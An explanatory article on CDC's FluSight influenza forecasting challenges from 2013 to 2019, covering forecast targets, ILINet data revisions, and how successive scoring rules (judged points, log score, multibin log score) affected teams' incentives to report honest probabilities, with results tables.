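# Influenza forecasting competitions and how their scoring rules affect what teams report

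## What flu forecasting challenges ask for and when a score rewards honesty

FluSight is the yearly influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Research teams from outside the agency submit forecasts every week during the flu season, and CDC scores them after the season ends. The first challenge covered the winter of 2013–14. By the 2025–26 season, according to CDC, roughly 30 teams were forecasting hospital admissions and emergency department visits each week. Until 2020, teams instead forecast the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and much of the dispute over how to score flu forecasts dates from those years.

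Teams submit probabilities, such as a 20% chance that the season peaks in the third week of January. *Results from the second year of a collaborative effort to forecast influenza* (Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) compares this with a weather forecast, where a stated chance of rain lets people decide whether to carry an umbrella. That works only if the forecaster believes the stated chance. Under a badly chosen scoring rule, a team can score better on average by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. CDC has changed its scoring method several times. From 2015 to 2019 it counted near misses as correct, and it later moved to the weighted interval score, which grades forecasts in a different format. For any such rule, one can work out whether teams get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

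### The quantity that teams forecast

The figures came from ILINet, CDC's surveillance network of outpatient clinics and practices. More than 3,500 providers are enrolled, and about 2,200 report in a given week (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019, *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*). Each provider reports how many patients it saw and how many of them had influenza-like illness, defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than influenza (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018, *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*). The ILINet percentage is the share of patients with influenza-like illness after CDC weights the reports by state population.

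The ILINet percentage is the share of patient visits that are for flu-like illness, so it can change even when the number of flu cases doesn't. Other infections cause the same symptoms, and the percentage also moves when people stay away from the doctor for reasons unrelated to flu. In Thanksgiving week of 2018, the number of patients with flu-like illness hardly changed from the week before, going from 24,548 to 24,728, according to CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2018-2019 Season*. But about 146,000 fewer patients came in altogether, and the unweighted percentage rose from 2.1 to 2.4. Teams that forecast ILINet have to account for these holiday effects as well as the spread of flu. Brooks and colleagues find similar bumps around other holidays, with a peak or a smaller secondary peak often falling in the last week of December.

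### One week in November 2015

CDC's surveillance weeks run from Sunday to Saturday and are numbered from 1 to 52 or 53. Week 43 of 2015 ended on Saturday 31 October. CDC published the ILINet percentage for that week on Friday 6 November, and teams' forecasts were due on Monday 9 November. (The example comes from Biggerstaff and colleagues, who print the year as 2016, but the weekdays fit 2015.) Teams could also use any other data available before the deadline, and some used Twitter, Google search or weather data.

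On that Monday, the newest official figure was for a week that had ended nine days earlier. Teams had to forecast seven quantities, called targets. The four short-term targets were the ILINet percentages one, two, three and four weeks after that week, so their names are a little misleading. "One week ahead" meant 1 to 7 November, which was already over, and "two weeks ahead" meant the week in progress. Only the three- and four-week targets were for future weeks.

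The other three targets described the season as a whole. The onset week is the first of at least three consecutive weeks in which the ILINet percentage is at or above its baseline. CDC sets the baseline at the average percentage for the non-influenza weeks of the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations. The peak week is the week with the season's highest percentage, and the peak intensity is that percentage. All three vary a good deal from year to year. The national season of 2014–15 began in week 47 and peaked at 6.0% in week 52. The next one did not begin until week 3, in the second half of January, and peaked at 3.6% in week 10, as McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) report in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*.

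CDC's *Forecast Targets* explains why each target was chosen. Forecasting the onset gives the public time to get vaccinated before flu is widespread. It also helps clinicians know when to put influenza high on the list of possible diagnoses, which matters most for hospitalized and high-risk patients who need antiviral drugs early. Forecasts of the peak week help health services schedule staff and promote vaccination before most of the illness occurs, while forecasts of peak intensity indicate how large the surge of patients will be. Short-term forecasts cover the period between surveillance data, which describe past weeks, and seasonal targets, which may be months away. Much of this was still only hoped for in the 2010s. The uses that Lutz and colleagues could point to in 2019 were talking points, weekly summaries for CDC's leadership, public messages about the timing of the season, and emails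 and calls with state and local officials. They described hospital staffing and school closures as decisions that forecasts could guide.

For every target, a team spread its probability over bins, each a fixed range of values or a single week. The onset week had an extra bin for a season with no onset. Bins for percentages were one point wide in 2014–15, half a point in 2015–16 and a tenth of a point from 2016–17. The tenth-point bins ran up to 13%, with one more for everything above, so a forecast of a single percentage consisted of 131 probabilities. Teams could forecast the seven targets for the whole country and for ten regions, and Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, count 33 weekly submissions in a typical season. A single model could therefore produce more than 2,500 distributions a season, too many to adjust by hand.

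CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* defined the outcome as the value ILINet showed in week 28 of the following summer. For the 2015–16 season, this meant the figures of 22 July 2016, so a team that submitted its peak forecast on 9 November 2015 waited more than eight months for the outcome.

CDC waits because the published figures change as late reports come in. In mid-February of the 2018–19 season, CDC's table listed 17,973 patients with flu-like illness for the first week of October, and the next weekly edition listed 18,004. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* gives an example of a much larger revision. For the third week of 2015, CDC first reported 6.2% in Region 2 (New York and New Jersey), then 5.6% a week later, and finally 5.0%. The total change was twelve bins, each a tenth of a point wide. First estimates can be off by as much as 25% in either direction and keep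 changing for up to 40 weeks, according to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*.

Brooks and colleagues found that the first figures reported for a week tend to be too low early in the season and too high towards its end, so a team that takes them at face value in the autumn will expect too low and too late a peak. A revision can also move a week across the baseline and change the onset, or raise one of two similar peaks above the other. Peaks can tie exactly, because CDC rounds percentages to one decimal place before comparing them, as IQT Labs explains beside its display of the 2018–19 forecasts. In 2015–16 Region 8 had two peak weeks, 8 and 11, both at 2.2%, and CDC accepted either. An honest forecaster therefore keeps some probability on other weeks even after the peak seems to have passed.

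### Scoring rules and hedging

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported distribution and an outcome into a number. The ordinary log score, which CDC used in 2014–15 and again from 2019–20, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the team gave to the bin that occurred. A team that gave 0.6 to the correct onset week gets ln 0.6, or −0.51. The best possible score is 0, for a probability of 1 on the correct bin, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Higher log scores are better by this convention, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that most recent work uses the opposite convention, in which a score is a loss and lower is better. The weighted interval score follows the recent convention.

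A team doesn't know the outcome when it submits a forecast, so it can only judge a report by its expected score. This is the average of the scores the report would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the probability the team really gives that outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a better expected score than the belief itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Reporting something other than one's belief to get a better expected score is called hedging, a term that Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, takes from the literature on weather forecasts. Hedging in this sense includes exaggeration as well as caution.

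Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that the season will peak in week 5 and a 40% chance that it will peak in week 6. If she reports those probabilities, her expected log score is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673. If she exaggerates and reports 80% and 20%, it is 0.6 × ln 0.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2 = −0.778. The exaggerated report scores better than the honest one if the peak comes in week 5 (−0.223 against −0.511) but worse if it comes in week 6 (−1.609 against −0.916). Its expected score is lower because the loss in week 6 is large enough to outweigh the more likely gain in week 5.

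Now suppose that CDC dropped the logarithm and used a linear score, which awards the probability a team gave to the actual outcome. The honest report would then have an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a claim of complete certainty about week 5 would have an expected score of 0.60.

| Report for weeks 5 and 6 | Expected log score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (her belief) | −0.673 | 0.52 |
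| 80% and 20% | −0.778 | 0.56 |
| 100% and 0% | minus infinity | 0.60 |

Under a linear score, a forecaster's expected score is the average of the probabilities she believes, weighted by the probabilities she reports. That average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting 100% for the week she thinks most likely. A forecaster who is 51% sure of a week and one who is 99% sure would then send the health department the same report, and CDC would lose the information about uncertainty that it wanted from the exercise.

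The log score has no such flaw, for any belief and any number of bins, and the proof is short. Write pᵢ for the probability that the forecaster believes bin i to have, and qᵢ for the probability that she reports. What she gains in expected score by reporting q instead of p is

Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where the sums run over the bins that she thinks possible. If she reports zero for one of these, her expected score is minus infinity and she has clearly lost. Otherwise use the fact that ln x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. With x = qᵢ/pᵢ this gives

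Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The forecaster therefore lowers her expected score if her reported probability qᵢ differs from her belief pᵢ in any bin, which makes the ordinary log score strictly proper. In the example, exaggerating lowers her expected score by 0.105.

Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, CDC gave a score of −10 to any team that had put no probability on the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that a log score with such a floor is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes a bin has less than about one chance in 8,000 does better to report zero for it and spread that probability over the other bins, but her expected gain is tiny, at most about 0.00005 per bin.

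The choice of which weeks to score can also affect whether honesty is rewarded. An average of proper scores is itself proper, as Bracher and colleagues also say, so averaging over targets and regions does no harm. CDC, however, averaged only over the weeks in which it thought forecasts most useful, and those weeks depended on how the season went. For short-term forecasts in 2015–16, McGowan and colleagues started the count four weeks before onset. The national onset came in week 3, so a forecast from week 50 did not count, though it would have counted had the season begun one week earlier. Strictly speaking, a team that cares only about its expected score should then report what it would believe if it knew that the forecast would count. How far this differs from its actual belief depends on how much the timing of onset helps predict the next few weeks.

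### Belief, report and effort

The proof takes the forecaster's beliefs as given and shows that she does best by reporting them. But a score can also affect what a team comes to believe and where it spends its effort.

For most FluSight teams, the closest thing to a belief is a model's output, and people build and tune models to do well on some measure. Reich and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metric can affect how modellers construct their models. If the metric is improper, the model's output may drift towards whatever scores well, even if nobody on the team decided to misreport. It is then hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the team itself, to distinguish the team's belief from its report.

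Even strictly proper scores differ in how much work they make worthwhile for a forecaster. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) models an expert who can pay to flip a coin repeatedly and learn more about it before giving a forecast. Every proper rule leads her to report honestly what she has learned, but she stops flipping sooner under some rules than under others. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies forecasters who dislike risk, and it also separates the question of which rules make truthful reporting optimal from the question of which of those rules give the strongest incentive to acquire information. The proof above does not cover these forecasters because it assumes that a forecaster cares about her average score and not about how much it varies.

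A team forecasting several targets also has to decide which to work on. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that the usual practice of averaging the scores for separate tasks can be very far from the best way to reward effort. FluSight's overall score is an average of this kind, but the result comes from a model of a forecaster who weighs her score against the effort required, and FluSight teams have other motives as well. The log score adds another bias because it rewards proportional improvement. Raising the probability on the right bin from 0.04 to 0.05 adds 0.22 to the score, the same as raising it from 0.40 to 0.50. A team that wants to raise its average will therefore look for the target where a proportional improvement takes the least effort, whether or not health officials need that target most.

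## 2013 to 2015: from a judged prize to the logarithmic score

For its first challenge, in the winter of 2013–14, CDC offered one prize of $75,000 and asked a panel of judges to choose the winner without a scoring formula. It published the rules in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2013), on 25 November, and the first forecasts were due a week later. Eight more were due roughly every two weeks until 27 March, and a team that missed one could not win. CDC also required every team to use some digital data, such as tweets or web searches, which it hoped would complement its routine surveillance.

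### Points from a panel

Entrants forecast the start of the season, the peak week, the peak intensity and the duration, which was the number of weeks that the ILINet percentage stayed above baseline. Judges marked each entry out of 100. Of those points, 65 depended on how the forecasts turned out: 10 for the start, 10 for the peak week, 25 for intensity (which covered both the peak value and the duration) and 20 for "timeliness and reliability". Another 25 were for methodology, and 10 were for how much of the country the team's data covered. Teams that also forecast the ten regions could earn up to 50 bonus points, five per region. A lead judge from CDC's Influenza Division then picked the winner from the entries with the highest average scores.

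A bad regional forecast earned no points but carried no penalty, so teams had a reason to submit one even if they had no confidence in it. In awarding reliability points, judges had to consider whether a team's predictions had varied widely from one submission to the next, but honest predictions do vary when new information arrives. A team that saw flu rising fast in December and moved its predicted peak forward by several weeks risked losing points that it could have kept by sticking to the old date. The rules let the judges decide how severely to treat such a change.

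Sixteen individuals or teams registered for CDC's *Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge*, and nine completed all the required forecasts (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016). Two of the nine submitted more than one version, which made 13 forecasts per round. Six teams used Twitter and five used Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from searches and had overestimated it in recent seasons.

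The season began in week 48, at the end of November, peaked at 4.6% in week 52 and lasted 14 weeks. On 2 December, the median forecast for the peak was week 5, five weeks too late. Biggerstaff and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if it came within one week, or one percentage point, of the ILINet value. By that standard, one of the 13 forecasts in the first round was accurate for peak week.

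| Forecast due | Latest ILINet week available | Start accurate (of 13) | Peak week accurate | Peak intensity accurate | Duration accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | 46 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 19 December | 49 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 January | 51 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 January | 1 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 January | 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 27 March | 11 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

Forecasts of the peak week improved mostly after the peak had passed. On 2 January, with figures up to week 51, only two were accurate. Six were accurate once the week 52 figure was out, and 11 by the end of January. The December forecasts look better on peak intensity, but they counted as accurate if they were within one percentage point, a generous margin when past peaks had ranged from 2.4% to 7.7%. Fewer forecasts gave the correct start of the season in late March than in early January, even though CDC's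 tables showed it by then.

### What a one-week margin rewards

Suppose a forecaster gets a point only if the week she names is within one week of the peak. Her expected score is the total probability she gives to that week and the weeks just before and after it. She should therefore name the middle of the three-week window she thinks most likely to contain the peak, even if she thinks another week is more likely to be the peak.

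| Week | 52 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief that the peak falls in this week | 30% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Her expected score if she names this week | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

This forecaster thinks week 52 is the most likely peak, perhaps because of the usual holiday bump, but she does best by naming week 4. In an extreme case, a forecaster who is certain the peak will come in week 1 or week 3 should name week 2, because she is sure to get the point even though she expects no chance of a peak that week.

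The margin also gives her no reason to report how uncertain she is. She names the same week, and gets the same point if she is right, whether she is 55% or 95% confident in the window around week 4.

Probably few teams reasoned this way in 2013. Under the rules in the Federal Register, judges were to consider whether a model "accurately" predicted each quantity, and the rules did not mention a margin. Part of the methodology mark was for stating uncertainty, for example with a confidence interval or a probability. The winner, Jeffrey Shaman's team at Columbia University, did this well. According to CDC's *Predict the Influenza Season*, Shaman estimated how reliable his forecasts were as the season went on and presented them like a meteorologist's chance of rain.

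The judges had no criterion for checking whether a team's stated confidence was justified, and they would have had trouble applying one. Some teams gave no measure of confidence, some wrote "high", "medium" or "low", and others gave intervals or probabilities. The judges found the entries hard to compare, and CDC developed a standard format for the next season.

### Weekly probabilities in 2014–15

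CDC also dropped the prize money. Reed, in *How Bad Will the Flu Season Get?*, writes that teams still took part for the honour of being the most accurate, though competing for first place creates incentives even without prize money. CDC invited the first year's teams back, and together they agreed on the targets and the score before the season began. They removed duration, which did not answer a key public health question on its own, and added the four short-term targets.

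Teams now submitted forecasts every week, 32 times between 20 October 2014 and 25 May 2015. For each target they had to spread their probability over fixed bins. Targets measured as percentages had 11 bins, ten of them one percentage point wide and one for everything from 10% up. CDC applied the ordinary log score, which is strictly proper, so a forecaster with the beliefs in the table above would now do best by reporting all six probabilities unchanged. Five teams took part with seven models.

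Because the bins were wide and had sharp edges, a hundredth of a percentage point could decide whether a forecast scored well or badly. That season's peak was 5.99%, which falls in the bin from 5% to 6%, but rounding it to 6.0% moves it to the next bin. A team that gave 60% to the lower bin and 5% to the upper would score −0.51 with the unrounded figure and −3.00 with the rounded one. The team should still have reported its belief about each bin.

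### Forecast skill

An average log score is hard to interpret, so CDC exponentiated it to get a number between 0 and 1, which it called forecast skill. If a team gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the outcomes of n forecasts, then

skill = exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n] = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A team that gave the outcome a probability of 0.5 one week and 0.02 the next has a skill of 0.10, while the ordinary average is 0.26. Biggerstaff and colleagues, in their report on the second season, explain that they wanted the heavier penalty because forecasts that give a low probability to what then happens are especially bad for decisions. The choice also affects whether teams report honestly, because averaging the probabilities themselves would have meant using the linear score, which rewards claims of certainty.

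Exponentiating the average doesn't change the order of the teams, but it can change what a team reports if the team cares about its expected skill instead of its expected log score. This is because the peak week has only one outcome for the whole season. Suppose a forecaster believes throughout that week 5 has a 60% chance and week 6 a 40% chance. If she reports this in every round, her skill will be either 0.6 or 0.4, so her expected skill is 0.52. If she reports 100% for week 5 every time, she has a 60% chance of a skill of 1 and otherwise gets almost 0, so her expected skill is 0.60. She therefore has the same incentive to exaggerate as under the linear score. The effect weakens when CDC averages over many targets and regions with separate outcomes, and a team that wants the best expected log score has no reason to exaggerate.

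National results varied widely:

| Target | Lowest skill | Highest skill | Historical average | Models (of 7) above the historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset week | below 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 4 |
| Peak week | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Peak intensity | below 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1 |
| One week ahead | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 3 |
| Three weeks ahead | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2 |
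| Four weeks ahead | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2 |

The historical average is a simple forecast that CDC built from earlier seasons for comparison. An even simpler forecast, with the same probability for each of the 11 percentage bins, would have a skill of 1/11, or 0.09. Five of the seven models had a lower skill than that on peak intensity. They must have put most of their probability on the wrong bins, which the ordinary log score penalizes heavily even if the wrong bin is next to the right one.

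No model did well on every target. Forecast B, which combined epidemic equations with humidity data, had the highest combined skill for the three seasonal targets (0.21) but only 0.05 for the short-term ones. Forecast E, which pooled many people's predictions, led on all four short-term targets, with a combined skill of 0.38, but its skill for peak intensity was below 0.01. The journal's table marks B as the winner, while the accepted manuscript of Biggerstaff and colleagues marks both B and E.

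CDC based these figures on periods it chose after the season rather than on all 32 rounds. It counted 12 forecasts for onset (20 October to 5 January), 26 for the peak week and peak intensity (up to 13 April), and 20 for the short-term targets (1 December to 13 April). Teams could not know these dates in advance, so it was hard to tailor forecasts to them.

The long periods included many forecasts made after the event. CDC published the figure for the peak week on 5 January, and 14 of the 26 scored peak forecasts were due after that. By then, teams could see the likely peak week in the published data, though revisions or a second peak might still have changed it. The historical average did not use the current season's figures for this target, so beating it was easier than it sounds. If Forecast B had been certain of week 52 in all 14 late rounds, its overall skill of 0.49 would imply a skill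 of only 0.21 in the first 12.

### The floor at −10

Bracher and colleagues point out that CDC's floor of −10 makes the log score improper. A short calculation shows when a forecaster can gain from the floor and why the gain is so small.

Let p be the probability that she gives to some very unlikely bin. Suppose she reports zero for it and scales up the other bins so that the total is still 1. If the unlikely bin occurs, she scores −10 instead of ln p. If any other bin occurs, her score rises by −ln(1 − p), which for small p is almost exactly p. Her expected gain is therefore

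p(−10 − ln p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ p(−9 − ln p).

This is positive when ln p is below −9, so dropping the bin raises her expected score when she believes its probability is below e⁻⁹, or 0.00012. The threshold is higher than e⁻¹⁰, the probability whose logarithm is −10, because the probability she removes from the unlikely bin improves her score in all the others.

The gain is largest at p = e⁻¹⁰, where it is only 0.000045. It is small because she can gain only from bins that she thinks will almost never occur, which leaves her very little probability to move to the others. Twenty such bins would add less than 0.001 to her expected score.

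As CDC described the rule for 2014–15, a probability of zero for the actual outcome scored −10, but this limit did not apply to very small probabilities. A team that gave the outcome a probability of 0.00001 would have scored −11.5, worse than if it had given zero. *R/score_entry.R*, part of a software package for scoring later seasons, raises every score below −10 to −10. This corrects the anomaly but leaves the threshold for dropping a bin at e⁻⁹.

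Assigning zero probability could still greatly reduce the skill of a team with an overconfident model. If a team gave the eventual outcome a probability of 0.5 in eleven rounds and zero in the twelfth, its skill would fall from 0.5 to 0.23. If it had given the outcome a 1% chance in the twelfth round, its skill would have been 0.36.

### Missing forecasts and totals that were not 1

A missing forecast also scored −10, and CDC kept this penalty in later seasons. The penalty can't reward a false probability, since a team that submits nothing gets the same score whatever happens. It gave teams a strong reason to submit every week, because even a team whose model had crashed could give each percentage bin an equal chance and score −2.4 instead of −10. It also stopped teams from raising their averages by skipping the weeks that looked hardest. But it means that forecast skill partly measures how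 consistently a team submitted. A team with a skill of 0.37 over 25 rounds would drop to 0.26 if it missed the 26th.

CDC also accepted forecasts whose probabilities added up to anything from 0.9 to 1.1, presumably to allow for rounding. Forecasts outside that range scored −10. If CDC scored the probabilities as submitted, a team could multiply them all by 1.1 and raise its log score by ln 1.1, about 0.095, whatever the outcome. That is about 2,000 times the most it could expect to gain from the floor by dropping a bin. Multiplying by 1.1 every week would raise a team's forecast skill by a tenth, enough to take the best short-term model from 0.38 to 0.42.

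It is unclear whether the loophole was open in 2014–15, because Biggerstaff and colleagues give the limits and the penalty but mention no rescaling. The package for later seasons includes a function, *Normalize probabilistic predictions*, that divides each probability by the total if the total is between 0.9 and 1.1. Another function, *Remove invalid predicted probabilities for scoring*, voids forecasts with totals outside that range. Dividing by the total cancels any gain from inflation, but whoever does the scoring has to run the normalization separately, because the scoring function takes the logarithm of the probabilities as it receives them.

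Even without rescaling, a team would have had no reason to distort the relative sizes of its probabilities. If its report had to add up to 1.1, it would have got the best expected score by multiplying each probability it believed by 1.1, and health officials could have recovered those beliefs by dividing by the total. But scores would have been a less fair way to compare teams, because a team that inflated its probabilities could have overtaken a slightly better team that did not.

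## 2015 to 2019: counting near misses as correct

For 2015–16, CDC halved the width of its percentage bins and began giving credit for near misses. If the season peaked in week 10, CDC added up the probabilities a team gave to weeks 9, 10 and 11 and took the logarithm of the total. Forecasters call this the multibin log score. CDC used it for four seasons, then returned to the ordinary log score in 2019–20, after Bracher showed that the multibin score was improper.

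### The two versions of the score

With one neighbouring bin on each side, a team whose outcome falls in bin i scores

S = ln(pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁).

CDC gave the example of a team that assigns a probability of 0.2 to an onset in week 44, 0.3 to week 45 and 0.1 to week 46. If the season starts in week 45, CDC adds the three probabilities and the team scores ln 0.6, or −0.51. The ordinary log score would be ln 0.3, or −1.20. The team would also have scored −0.51 by putting the whole 0.6 on week 46 and nothing on week 45. CDC always counted three bins, using the first three or last three if the outcome fell in the first or last bin.

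In 2015–16, the bins were half a percentage point wide, so the three that counted as correct covered 1.5 points. When CDC moved to tenth-point bins in 2016–17, it counted five neighbours on each side, for a total of eleven bins, or 1.1 points. For onset week and peak week, it still counted one neighbour on each side. Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018) describe the eleven-bin version for the 2016–17 challenge in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, and CDC used it until 2018–19. Some descriptions treat the two versions as one rule. For instance, Lutz and colleagues write that CDC decided on the score before the 2015–16 season and used it every year afterwards.

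The later version, which used tenth-point bins, also centred the window better on the observed value. The national peak of 2015–16 was 3.6%, in the bin from 3.5% to 4.0%, so the window ran from 3.0% to 4.5%. A forecast could be 0.9 points too high and still get full credit, but only 0.6 points too low. With tenth-point bins, the window would have run from 3.1% to 4.2%.

When two weeks tied for the peak, CDC counted both weeks and the week on either side of each as correct. Weeks 8 and 11 tied in Region 8 in 2015–16, so teams got credit for any probability they put on weeks 7 to 12, six weeks instead of three. This didn't help teams much, since the median model's skill for that region's peak week was only 0.02.

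### CDC's reasons for the window

According to McGowan and colleagues, CDC wanted revisions to the ILINet percentage to affect scores less. The 2014–15 peak, 5.99% before rounding and 6.0% after, shows how much difference the window of values counted as correct could make. Suppose a team gave a 20% probability to a peak between 5.0% and 5.5%, 40% to 5.5–6.0%, 4% to 6.0–6.5% and 1% to 6.5–7.0%, with each probability spread evenly across its range.

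| Rule | Score if the peak is 5.99% | Score if the peak is 6.0% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point bins, no neighbours (2014–15) | −0.51 | −3.00 | 2.5 |
| Half-point bins, one neighbour (2015–16) | −0.45 | −0.80 | 0.35 |
| Tenth-point bins, five neighbours (from 2016–17) | −0.73 | −0.82 | 0.08 |

When a revision moves the outcome into the next bin, the range of values counted as correct still shifts by half a point with half-point bins, but by only a tenth of a point with tenth-point bins.

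The window covered revisions better in some regions than in others. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared first and final figures over seven seasons and found that nearly 90% of the first figures were within half a point of the final one. In Region 5, fewer than 1% of figures moved further than that, but in Region 9 more than half did. Teams could also allow for revisions in their forecasts, as Brooks and colleagues did by estimating from past seasons how much the latest figures were likely to change. This weakens the case for using the window to handle revisions, because a team that expects them can widen its distribution and still use the ordinary log score.

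CDC's other reason was that small errors don't matter to forecast users. Brooks and colleagues write that CDC designed the score in consultation with the teams and intended the margin to cover only errors too small to significantly affect policymakers' decisions. Reich and colleagues call this "accuracy of practical significance". Lutz and colleagues describe the margin as a compromise between fine bins under a strictly proper score and the coarser categories that suit communication and decisions.

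The size of the margin was a judgement, and CDC used the same one everywhere. In 2015–16, activity peaked at 2.2% in Region 8 and 5.6% in Region 6, so an error of half a percentage point was almost a quarter of the peak in Region 8 and less than a tenth of the peak in Region 6. If forecast errors grow with the level of activity, it is harder to stay within a fixed margin in a severe season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* notes that forecasts tended to score lower in seasons with more flu under the eleven-bin version.

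### Results of the 2015–16 challenge

Eleven teams took part with 14 models, and submitted forecasts every week from 2 November 2015 to 16 May 2016. CDC also made an ensemble by averaging all the submitted distributions with equal weights. Its historical average drew on the seasons since 1997–98, leaving out the 2009–10 pandemic. McGowan and colleagues report these skills for the national targets:

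| Target | Median model | Best model | Ensemble | Historical average | Models (of 14) above the historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset week | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Peak week | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Peak intensity | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 9 |
| One week ahead | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 9 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 7 |
| Three weeks ahead | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 6 |
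| Four weeks ahead | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 3 |

Most models gave useful estimates for the week that had just ended. At four weeks ahead, only three models did better than a forecast that used no data from the current season.

The ensemble did better than the historical average on all seven targets, though only slightly for the onset week. Between one and five models did better than the ensemble on each target, but not always the same ones. Averaging itself explains part of the ensemble's advantage over a typical model. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, so, apart from the effects of the floor at −10, an equal-weight ensemble can't score worse than its members do on average. If one model gives the outcome almost no chance, that model scores very badly, but the ensemble's probability is at most a fourteenth lower than the average of the other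 models. Averaging doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will beat the historical average, so that result is better evidence that the forecasts contained information.

Some of the other figures are lower because teams entered late and CDC scored their missing forecasts as −10. One model, whose first forecast used data up to week 4, missed five of the 19 scored weeks and had a one-week skill of 0.06. Its skill on the other 14 weeks works out at about 0.8. Replacing 0.06 with 0.8 would raise the median only from 0.66 to 0.70.

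McGowan and colleagues also found that models from teams that had competed the year before did better than those from newcomers, and that models combining several methods did better than those using one. Models that used only ILINet data beat those that added other sources, such as Twitter or weather data, on six of the seven targets. The 14 models differed in many ways at once, so these comparisons can't show what caused the differences in performance. For example, experienced teams may have done better because they learned from taking part, or because weaker teams had dropped out.

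### The same forecasts under the old rule

Whether a skill of 0.66 means a 66% chance of being right depends on what CDC counted as right. McGowan and colleagues rescored the 2015–16 forecasts using the one-point bins of 2014–15 and did not count neighbouring bins as correct. The median one-week skill fell from 0.66 to 0.34.

| Median national skill | Onset week | Peak week | Peak intensity | One week ahead | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |
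|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16, multibin score | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 2015–16, scored by the 2014–15 rules | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2014–15 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The paper gives two accounts of how CDC had scored the onset and peak weeks in 2014–15. A note to the table says that only the exact week counted, while the methods section suggests that neighbouring weeks counted too. The lower re-scored figures for both targets are consistent with the note.

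The old window was two-thirds as wide as the new one, but skill was often more than a third lower under it, partly because outcomes could fall near the edge of a bin. For example, a bell-shaped forecast might be centred exactly on an outcome of 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The old bin, from 2% to 3%, contains 59% of the forecast's probability, because most of the probability below 2.1% falls outside the bin. The 2015–16 window, from 1.5% to 3.0%, contains 92%, and the later eleven-bin window contains 83%.

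Without the re-scoring, median one-week skill would seem to have risen almost fivefold in a year, from 0.14 to 0.66. Under the previous season's rule, it rose about two and a half times, to 0.34. McGowan and colleagues think better models are the most likely explanation for this smaller rise, because short-term skill improved in places where the season took quite different courses. But 2015–16 was probably also easier to forecast. The historical average uses the same simple method every year, and its one-week skill rose more than threefold, from 0.12 to 0.41. The rule change only doubled the median model's skill, so unless it raised the historical average's scores much more than the models', the milder season must have helped as well.

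Lutz and colleagues list a best one-week skill of 0.89 for 2015–16, 0.60 for 2016–17 and 0.54 for 2017–18. These scores could have fallen without teams getting worse, because the window of values counted as correct had shrunk from 1.5 points to 1.1 and the 2017–18 outbreak was unusually large. Reich and colleagues' study of that season's ensemble forecasts describes it as one of the largest seasonal outbreaks in 15 years. Comparisons between models in the same season, or with the historical average under the same rule, are safer than comparisons between years.

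### Twenty-two models over seven seasons

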